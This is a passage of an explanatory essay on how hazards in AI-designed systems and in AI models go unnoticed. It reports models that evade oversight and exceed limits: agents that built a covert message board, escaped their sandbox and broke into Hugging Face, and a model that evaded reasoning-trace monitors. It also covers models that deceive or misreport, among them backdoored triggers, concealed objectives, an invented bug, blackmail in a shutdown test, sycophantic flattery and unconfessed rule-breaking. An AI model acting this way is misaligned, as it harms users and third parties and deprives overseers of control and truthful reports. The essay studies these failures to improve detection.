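After several thousand rounds, which took two to three weeks, the output stayed at one voltage for the first tone and at another for the second. This was strange because Thompson had not provided a clock, which an engineer would normally add to measure intervals much longer than a cell's reaction time. Each cell reacts within billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to complete a cycle.

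To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at a constant value and watched for changes. He could disable more than half without any effect. But some of the cells that did matter had no connection through which they could influence the output. They must have affected the others by a route that circuit diagrams don't show, such as the power supply or the electromagnetic fields around the wires. When he loaded the same string onto a different part of the same chip, the circuit performed worse. It also worked only over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range in the laboratory while it evolved.

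If a firm had put this circuit in a cold store, the temperature limit would have been a hazard, and nobody could have learned about it from the program that designed it. The program worked only with 1,800 digits and a score, and had no concept of temperature, voltage or electromagnetic fields. A failure would not quite fit John Downer's idea of an epistemic accident, since the program had no beliefs at all, and so no false belief about temperature.

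Still, the hazard was "unknown but findable". Thompson found it by changing the temperature, which is an obvious test for an electronic part. A hazard is harder to find when it depends on a condition that no one thinks to vary. *The Evolved Radio* (2002), by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. Some of the circuits that scored well instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. These circuits would have passed every test in that laboratory as long as the computers were on.

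### Radio chips that nobody can explain

*Deep-Learning Enabled Generalized Inverse Design* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2024) applies a modern version of this approach to the wireless chips in phones and radar. Tiny metal structures on these chips guide high-frequency signals. Engineers usually build these structures from a small set of familiar shapes whose behavior they understand. The researchers instead divided the surface into small squares, each of which could be metal or bare.

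Such a grid allows far too many patterns to try. With 16 squares on each side, there would be

2^256 ≈ 10^77

of them. Simulating even one pattern accurately is slow, so the researchers trained a neural network on simulated examples until it could predict almost at once how a new pattern would handle a signal. A search program then used these predictions to find patterns that did what the researchers wanted. The results look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, said in the university's announcement: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

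People understand these chips better than that remark suggests. Thompson's circuit depended on effects that the program's description of it left out, but the laws that govern the radio chips are well known. Engineers can simulate a finished pattern in full and then measure the real chip, but they can't say what each part is for. In an ordinary filter, an engineer can identify the piece of metal that sets the frequency and guess what will happen if the factory makes it slightly too wide. In a pattern that looks random, any square might matter, so a tester has little basis for deciding which ones to check.

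Unlike Thompson's program, the neural network has learned a relationship between patterns and signals, but it still cannot give a reason for a design. If the simulations it learned from left out heat, its predictions will leave out heat too. Sengupta also said that people still have to correct the system's mistakes, so the researchers do not yet rely on its designs without checking them.

### Training as a designer

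Language models are themselves products of a search. Training adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, to bring a model's output closer to what its developers want. Nobody chooses the individual numbers, and training produces no record of what they do. A model that can reason about what it designs can therefore still have hazards of its own that nobody put there on purpose.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a hazard by accident and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were "misaligned". Some said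 that AI should enslave humans, for example, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention to deceive the user seems to have mattered.

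In another version, the training examples had flawed code only when the request included a certain marker. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and almost never without it. A tester who did not know about the marker would have been in the same position as the laboratory that tried 1,000 of the controller's 100,000 states.

There is unusually good evidence that people had not foreseen this. Before publishing, the researchers showed colleagues a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The colleagues found the real ones highly surprising, and hindsight bias could not affect their answers because they did not know which results were real. The survey can't rule out that someone had predicted it. And the hazard was easy to find once anyone looked, since the test consists of training a model and asking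 it questions.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

The same thing happened with a harmful trait. A model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers also removed from them any numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy trained on these lists gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. Other language models could not reliably detect the traits in the data.

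Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that two models start out identical and that training shifts the first one's internal numbers by a small amount d. Its output on some input then differs from the second model's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each internal number affects the output. If the second model learns to copy the first one's output, a small training step of size a shifts its own numbers by aJᵀJd. To see whether this shift points in the same direction as the first model's, multiply the two together:

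d · (aJᵀJd) = a‖Jd‖².

A square can't be negative, so the second model never moves away from the first and usually moves toward it. This holds whether the output is about owls, numbers or anything else. The argument depends on the models starting out the same, and in the experiments the traits generally failed to pass between models of different families.

Cloud and colleagues call the effect surprising, though a survey of people who had not seen the result would be better evidence that it was. Researchers had known for years that a model can learn more from another model's output than the correct answers it contains, and the derivation takes only a few lines, so a specialist who asked the right question could have predicted the effect. But a developer who filters training data by reading it would have had almost no chance of detecting the hazard, because the numbers contained nothing a reader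 could notice.

### Models that can describe their own flaws

A trained model can nevertheless have some knowledge of what training did to it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of a behavior and then asked the models to describe themselves. One set of examples was insecure code. None of the examples called the code insecure or described the model. When asked, a model trained on this code wrote, "The code I write is insecure." It also rated its code as less secure than models trained on secure code rated theirs.

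A simple explanation is that the model recognizes bad code and has learned to produce it, and that training linked both to its description of itself. If so, the result doesn't require any mysterious self-awareness. The information was there and a plain question brought it out, which is what matters to a tester.

This may not help a tester much, because the model described a general tendency without pointing to a line in a particular program. Hearing "my code often has faults" does not narrow a tester's search the way a hint about the restart routine would have in the refrigeration case. Betley, Bao and colleagues found the same limit with hidden triggers. Some models could tell that their behavior depended on an unusual feature of the request, but they generally could not name the trigger when asked directly.

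The reviewers in the Bun project did better, since they identified specific lines and explained what would go wrong. Sumner does not report how many faults they caught, so the share they missed is unknown. The reviewers could also compare the new code against the original Zig code, and the designer of something new would have no such standard.

Research is harder to check than code. In the CORE-Bench test, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and could do nearly all of the test fifteen months later. Being able to reproduce results helps a model notice when a paper's numbers don't follow from its data. It doesn't help much in detecting a flawed method, because a flawed analysis can produce the same wrong answer every time someone runs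 it.

### What "knows" can mean for each designer

It hardly makes sense to say that a search program like Thompson's "knows" anything. At most, its records might contain information that a person could extract. If Thompson's program had tested every circuit at several temperatures and saved the scores, an engineer could have learned about the hazard by reading the temperature limit from the file, but the program still would not have known about it.

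A language model can know about a hazard in several senses, which call for different checks:

- It has written the hazard down, in a comment or a report. Someone has to read it.
- It would describe the hazard if asked. Someone has to ask, and the answer has to be honest.
- It would find the hazard if it examined the design again. Someone has to pay for the second look.
- Its internal state carries information about the hazard that never appears in its output, which researchers call latent knowledge. Someone has to examine the model itself.

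The third sense is the broadest, because a strong model with unlimited time might derive many hazards from the design. It needs the same limit as distributed knowledge, so the model counts as having known of a hazard only if it would see the danger soon after someone pointed it to the right part of the design.

A model that reports a fault has also not shown that it knows of one, because a reviewer told to assume the code is wrong will object to sound code too. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contain a serious fault, and the reviewer objects to 90% of the faulty functions and 10% of the sound ones. It will raise 9 correct objections and 999 mistaken ones, so fewer than 1% of its objections will be correct. Counting only the functions that a second reviewer with the same error rates also rejects would raise this to 7.5% if the two made their mistakes independently, but two copies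 of one model probably would not.

The model can settle the matter by demonstrating the fault. If it flags the restart routine and gives the exact moment in the defrost when a power dip leaves the drain valve open, the laboratory can check the claim with one test.

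## Does an AI tell its testers what it knows?

A language model can use a piece of information but leave it out of its answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models exam questions with misleading hints. When a model chose the answer the hint pointed to, 55% of the time it mentioned the hint while working on the question but not in its answer. A tester who asks a model about a system it designed and reads only the reply could miss a hazard in the same way.

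### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to illustrate the general problem. An AI protects a diamond by operating the vault's sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would like best. Many of the possible sequences are too complicated for people to follow.

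Some sequences of actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. This is latent knowledge, and with it the owner would know whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious remedy is to train another part of the AI, a reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. But people can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

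- A *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and puts it into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator's answer depends on the predictor's internal state, while the human simulator's answer depends on what a person can see. In every training example people can tell what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same training scores. They differ only when what people see misleads them, which is when the owner needs the reporter. Errors in the training answers give the human simulator a higher score. If people get 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, the direct translator matches 990 of the training answers and the human simulator matches all 1,000.

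Suppose an AI had designed the refrigeration controller, and the laboratory had used faults it already understood to train the AI to answer safety questions. A human simulator would report the faults a competent tester would find anyway, and it would call the restart routine safe.

This is a worst-case argument, in which Christiano and colleagues looked for a conceivable situation where the training would fail. They wrote that it isn't obvious which reporter real training would produce. Their organization, the Alignment Research Center, later held a contest for solutions. One idea that earned an honorable mention in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. That would rule out a pure human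 simulator, but a reporter could still give different answers that aren't true.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a newer approach that trains a model under oversight of varying quality and tells it how good the oversight is. After training, people ask the model for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, hoping it will draw on knowledge that none of its real evaluators had. The model still has to generalize beyond the best evaluator it was trained with, and people would have trouble checking whether it had done so correctly.

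### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many models write a *reasoning trace*, the text they produce while working on a problem, before they answer. Testers could read the trace to learn what influenced the answer if it included everything that did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether it does by adding hints to exam questions. The two models they studied usually left the hint out of the trace, and they hardly ever mentioned exploiting a flaw in how a program scored their work.

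Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. The 498 multiple-choice questions came with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion, a leaked answer or information about how the grader worked. When a hint changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it least often, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9%. Of the six kinds of hint, models were least likely to acknowledge following an answer they had supposedly given before, at 35.5%. How developers had trained a model predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

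For the companion paper, Young searched the traces and the answers separately for words related to the hint:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 cases (32.4%) | 5,820 cases (55.4%) |
| Trace omits the hint | 48 cases (0.5%) | 1,236 cases (11.8%) |

How candid a model seems can depend on which text the tester reads. A tester who read only the answers would learn about the hint in 33% of cases, and one who also read the reasoning traces would learn about it in 88%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was the most open model when Young judged its full reasoning, but in 92.5% of its cases it mentioned the hint in the trace and left it out of the answer.

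These percentages are approximate. The search terms included "pattern" and "source", which can appear in a long trace for other reasons, and a model can acknowledge a hint in words that aren't on the list. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The count may also include questions on which a model would have made the same mistake without the hint.

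*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the method, arguing from tests on small and medium-sized models that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. This objection is relevant to deciding whether a model has misdescribed its reasoning, but it matters less to a tester, who needs the missing fact even if leaving it out doesn't count as unfaithful.

Hints are also unusually easy to leave out, because a model can follow one without any intermediate steps. A hazard that takes many steps to recognize is more likely to appear in the trace, because the model has to do the steps somewhere. It is uncertain how long this will remain true.

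OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning traces were less useful for monitoring than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to contain incriminating information. Part of the decline could be harmless, since OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often, so there was less to reveal. But better behavior can't explain why Astra sometimes escaped detection when OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning in innocent-looking text, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the trace.

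Gizmodo quoted a stronger statement from Astra's safety documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its traces. Gizmodo also pointed out that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring "fragile".

According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run a model's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune quoted worried less about Astra's own reasoning traces than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

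### Questioning a model that has something to hide

Researchers can measure how well questioning works by giving a model a secret and having an investigator who doesn't know it question the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 versions of a language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favoring a particular country, and was trained not to admit it. The investigator was another AI model, which could question each version up to a set limit and then make ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

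The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation. Success meant that at least one of the ten guesses was right, so a real tester might still have had to rule out up to nine wrong ones. The most effective tool, which had another model write many varied prompts for the version under investigation, raised the rate to 58.0%.

Tools for examining the model's internal state did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped with some of the easier versions, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one tool lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence and still not help, because the investigator rarely used the tool, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from it. Barry Turner had described people having the same trouble before disasters, when warnings were buried in irrelevant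 material.

The results also depended heavily on how a version had learned its behavior. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when the version had learned from documents describing the behavior, but the tools helped much less when it had learned from examples. Nobody knows which of these cases a hazard that arose by accident would resemble.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models that Chinese companies had trained to censor political topics, rather than models with planted secrets. Asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, for example, these models often refuse to answer or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. Showing a model examples of truthful answers on other subjects made it more truthful about the censored ones, and so did training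 it to be honest in general. No technique eliminated the falsehoods. Most usefully for testers, a censored model asked to judge its own answers could identify the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model could.

Asking the same question repeatedly also helps, though less than one might expect. Suppose a model gives the true answer 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten answers is true is

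1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

But a tester who does not already know the truth would then typically have one true answer and nine false ones, and going with the majority would give the wrong result. Casademunt and colleagues counted a fact as found only if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The tester does learn that the answers disagree, which is a good reason to investigate further. If the model never gives the true answer, the tester doesn't get even that clue. Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that produced both true and false answers, so their results don't show how often this happens.

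### Training a model to confess

An engineer who expects blame has a reason to stay quiet, and training can give a model a similar tendency. If a model gets a higher score for work that looks finished, admitting a shortcut lowers its score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that penalty. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, the researchers asked it for a confession listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the original answer.

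In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8% if it did so in half the cases and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

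A further experiment gives better evidence that the idea works. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. This was apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. The method also worked when the model answered without writing a trace, so it could become more useful if traces become harder to read. OpenAI ran the experiments on a small scale and calls the work a proof of concept.

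Almost all the failures occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realized it had made a mistake. This is a serious limitation for design hazards. In the Bun translation, Claude might have confessed to the temporary filename limit, which it had noted in a comment, but probably not to the broken live updates, because it apparently never noticed their cause.

A confession also covers only what the model was instructed to do. A refrigeration controller can meet every line of its specification and still restart with the drain valve open. A firm could instruct the model to report every hazard it knows of, and the confession would then cover the valve if the model had recognized the danger.

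### Reading words the model has not written

The vault's owner would not need an honest reporter if he could read the predictor's internal state directly. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a partial way of doing this with language models, called the Jacobian lens (Gurnee et al., *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change in h at one layer changes the numbers in the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get a table, J. To read a particular state, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own final step, W, which turns internal numbers into a score for every word:

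scores = W · norm(Jh),

where "norm" rescales the numbers. The words with the highest scores are the ones that this state generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later, even if it never writes them.

Some of the results are close to what a tester would want. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, one of the words the lens showed was "ERROR". In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug it had been asked to look for and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the invented bug.

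Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score models during training, and to conceal this objective from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its internal state even on unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective.

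But Gurnee and colleagues knew the objective and so knew which two words to look for. The investigator in AuditBench did not have that advantage, which may help explain why tools for examining internals helped it so little. (AuditBench came out before the Jacobian lens and did not test it.)

The words can also be ambiguous. "Fake" appeared when Claude invented a bug, when it read fabricated search results, and when it recognized that a situation was a test. A tester who sees the word has reason to look closer but still has to find out what it refers to.

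In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, which suggests a true rate below 1.7% by the 3/n rule. But the rule assumes that tests resemble real use, which isn't true if the model can tell them apart. When researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. The figures are rough, because the 180 runs used only six different prompts and suppressing the patterns may have had other effects.

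Anthropic estimates that the states the lens can read account for less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. The lens works best for ideas that the model can express as a single word. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six showed up at any one time, and new topics quickly replaced old ones. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practiced harmful behavior might not pass through the states the lens can read.

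These limits would make the controller's hazard hard to read. The hazard depends on how a power dip, a moment in the defrost and a valve are related. A tester might see "valve" and "power" among the words without learning how they are connected, and would see them only while the model was processing that part of the design.

### How a model differs from a human engineer

A human engineer can also give an incomplete account of her work. The useful comparison is between what testers can do with a model and what they can do with a person:

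| Difference | Does it favor disclosure? |
|---|---|
| Testers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times | Yes, if its answers vary |
| Testers can copy a model and question each copy separately | Yes, though the copies share the same blind spots |
| Testers can examine a model's internal state | Yes, but so far this gives clues more than answers |
| Developers can reward honesty separately from good work | Yes, for problems the model has recognized |
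| A model usually reports only when someone asks | No |
| Its working memory may end with the task | No |

The biggest advantage of questioning an AI instead of a person may be that testers can copy it. If a firm saves the full context a model had when it finished a design, testers can start every question from that same point. The FAA could not return Boeing's chief technical pilot to the day of his simulator flight and ask him a better question. Each copy also answers without access to the others' answers, so it can't adjust its own to match. But the copies all had the same training, so a hundred that agree are closer to one opinion than to a hundred.

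A model has no career to protect, but training may have rewarded it for leaving out bad news. If developers recognize this problem and are willing to accept work that looks less impressive, they can change those rewards more easily than a company can change what its employees fear.

An engineer's advantage is that she can act without being asked, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch. If a valve worries her, she can keep thinking about it over the weekend and call the laboratory on Monday. After finishing its task, a model does nothing more unless someone has set it up to continue, so its developers have to decide in advance when it should report and to whom.

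The other disadvantage is memory. A model's working memory is the text it has available during a task, and unless someone saves that text, the model keeps nothing of it afterwards. If a tester later asks why the drain valve opens on restart, a fresh copy can study the code and suggest a reason, but like a new employee reading a predecessor's drawings, it may give an explanation that is plausible and wrong. Saving the text solves this only if someone eventually reads it or uses it to question the model. A firm that wants to question the designer after an accident has to keep the model as well as the text, because testers can recreate the model's internal state only by running the same version on the same text.

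## Do AI companies and groups of AI agents lose track of what they know?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one of OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until nine days after it began. An AI company can neglect information it already has, much as NASA and General Motors did, and groups of AI agents can fail to combine what their members know.

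### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on April 28 it began restoring the earlier version.

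In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that automated tests of the updated model's behavior generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results and the users' response over the testers' impressions. Willison (2025) called this choice the biggest mistake in the affair.

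The user trial was badly suited to detecting flattery because it measured whether users liked the answers. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial. As with the Comet, a mistaken belief had shaped both the design and the test meant to check it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before the launch, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

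OpenAI discounted the testers' impressions, but the hazard was "unknown but findable" on the six-step scale. The testers had not identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A test aimed at flattery would probably have found it. Hindsight also makes the impressions look like a clearer warning than they were. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year but did not report how often testers had similar impressions of updates that turned out fine. It promised to block future launches on the basis of such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

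### Who knew about the message board

The Hugging Face attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software, and they also got onto the internet.

OpenAI published two accounts in August 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They show that employees had noticed parts of the problem weeks before the attack.

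| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
| June 27 | After an automatic alert, responders found that agents were using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
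| July 5 | The service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led to files in which agents had stored Hugging Face credentials | The two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident |

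The agents set up a new board on July 8 and attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI itself was a victim of the attack, which its own agents had carried out.

The hazard was at different steps in May, June and July, as different people learned about it. In May it was "not passed on", at least to the leaders who later needed the information. In June the responders understood that the agents were communicating, but the on-call staff discounted it. By July 5 it was partly unassembled. The leaders had evidence that agents had taken over a service, and colleagues had seen agents cooperating, but apparently no one put the two together. A leader who knew about the cooperation would have had reason to expect the agents to build another board.

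Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone hid the board from the leaders, so Vaughan's structural secrecy fits better than withholding. But the evidence about OpenAI's staff comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to study the agents' behavior, but the company's response was outside their scope. OpenAI's account of June 27 is credible because it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI said less about why the observation in May did not reach the leaders. It wrote that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs.

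Fortune (2026) emphasized that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI already used AI to check other models' reasoning traces for misconduct, but it had concentrated on its employees' coding agents, not on research runs. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is an easy test of the monitoring, because OpenAI improved its ability to detect this kind of behavior after studying the incident.

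An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on June 27 did not. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are supposed to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Boisjoly said that before the Challenger launch it was on those who wanted to stop.

The rule will be hard to follow if false alarms are common. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If a monitor wrongly raises a severe alert about one agent in 1,000, a run of 30,000 agents produces 30 false alarms. After each one, tired staff have more reason to assume that the next is false.

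### When outsiders found out

Other incidents took longer to come to light. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal. The company learned of it in August and told the US government on September 10. For at least a month the company did not know what its agents had done, and it then knew for at least ten days before telling the government. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, but the second depends on when the company decides to disclose the incident.

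Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. A reporting deadline also helps little until the company notices the incident.

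Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. Any cases it knew of would belong under "withheld", but its refusal doesn't show that it knew of any. Investigators with legal powers may learn more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the Alabama attorney general's office had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked the company to preserve its documents.

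### Agents that do not ask each other

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents. If each agent sees different information, silos can form among the agents too. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested for this with the hidden-profile method that psychologists had used on students.

In one of their tasks, four agents have to choose among three destinations. They all know that West City is across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town is through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't:

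- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together, these facts suggest that the bridge will flood and that the tunnel is blocked, so the agents should take the driveway to North Hill. Knowledge of each danger is split between two agents, as knowledge of the ammonia hazard was split between two engineers.

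Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the information. The higher figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept only those it usually solved with complete information but rarely with only one agent's share of it. They did not select tasks by how groups did after discussion, so the low group score is a real finding.

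People did better at pooling on the three tasks where the researchers compared them with GPT-4.1:

| | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Split information, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Split information, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Complete information | 60.4% | 73.3% |

When people each had only part of the information, discussion closed 54% of the gap between their performance and that of people who had all of it. For AI agents, it closed only 31%. GPT-4.1 was better than people at solving the problem but worse at collecting the facts.

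Models that reasoned better individually did not reliably do better in groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano did not benefit from discussion. Discussion seemed to help less in larger groups. It raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and by 0.6 points in groups of seven, though most group sizes had only five to seven tasks.

To find out where the groups were failing, Li and colleagues changed the rules of the discussion on 18 tasks:

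| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share one or two facts, say why the favorite may be wrong, then weigh the evidence and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them. They had failed because they agreed on an answer before anyone mentioned the facts against it. The exact gains are uncertain because scores vary a lot with the choice of tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on all 65 tasks but only 17.3% on these 18.

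Asking agents to be more open helped less than changing the procedure. In a smaller test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents reached only 46.7% when the researchers told them to share all their information. Making one agent argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Adding a devil's advocate to a group of agents is therefore risky unless someone has tested it on the same model.

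Newer models may do better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier. But *Consilience* (August 2026) still describes existing methods as partial solutions. It argues that a system needs to decide at each point whether to ask for missing evidence, challenge a claim or end the discussion.

### Why the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared so much

The agents in the July attack were much better at pooling what they knew. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, about 700 of whom joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and the agents together achieved things a single agent probably could not have.

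The most likely explanation is that these agents knew they were missing something. Many had a task they couldn't solve as intended, so they asked for help. The earliest message OpenAI found, from May, was a request for a missing file. In the hidden-profile tests, by contrast, each agent starts with a plausible answer and has no reason to suspect that the others know anything different. GM's engineers were in that position in 2005, while the state trooper in Wisconsin was more like the stuck agents.

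The comparison is not controlled, because most of the agents in the attack ran on a newer, unreleased model, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together in other settings. But it suggests an easy precaution for anyone who uses several agents to review a design, which is to tell the agents that their information might differ and make each one look for a reason the favorite could be wrong. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised their score on three tasks to 36.7%, and making them look for such reasons was part of the procedure that raised it to 80.0% on the larger set.

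### Could one AI read everything?

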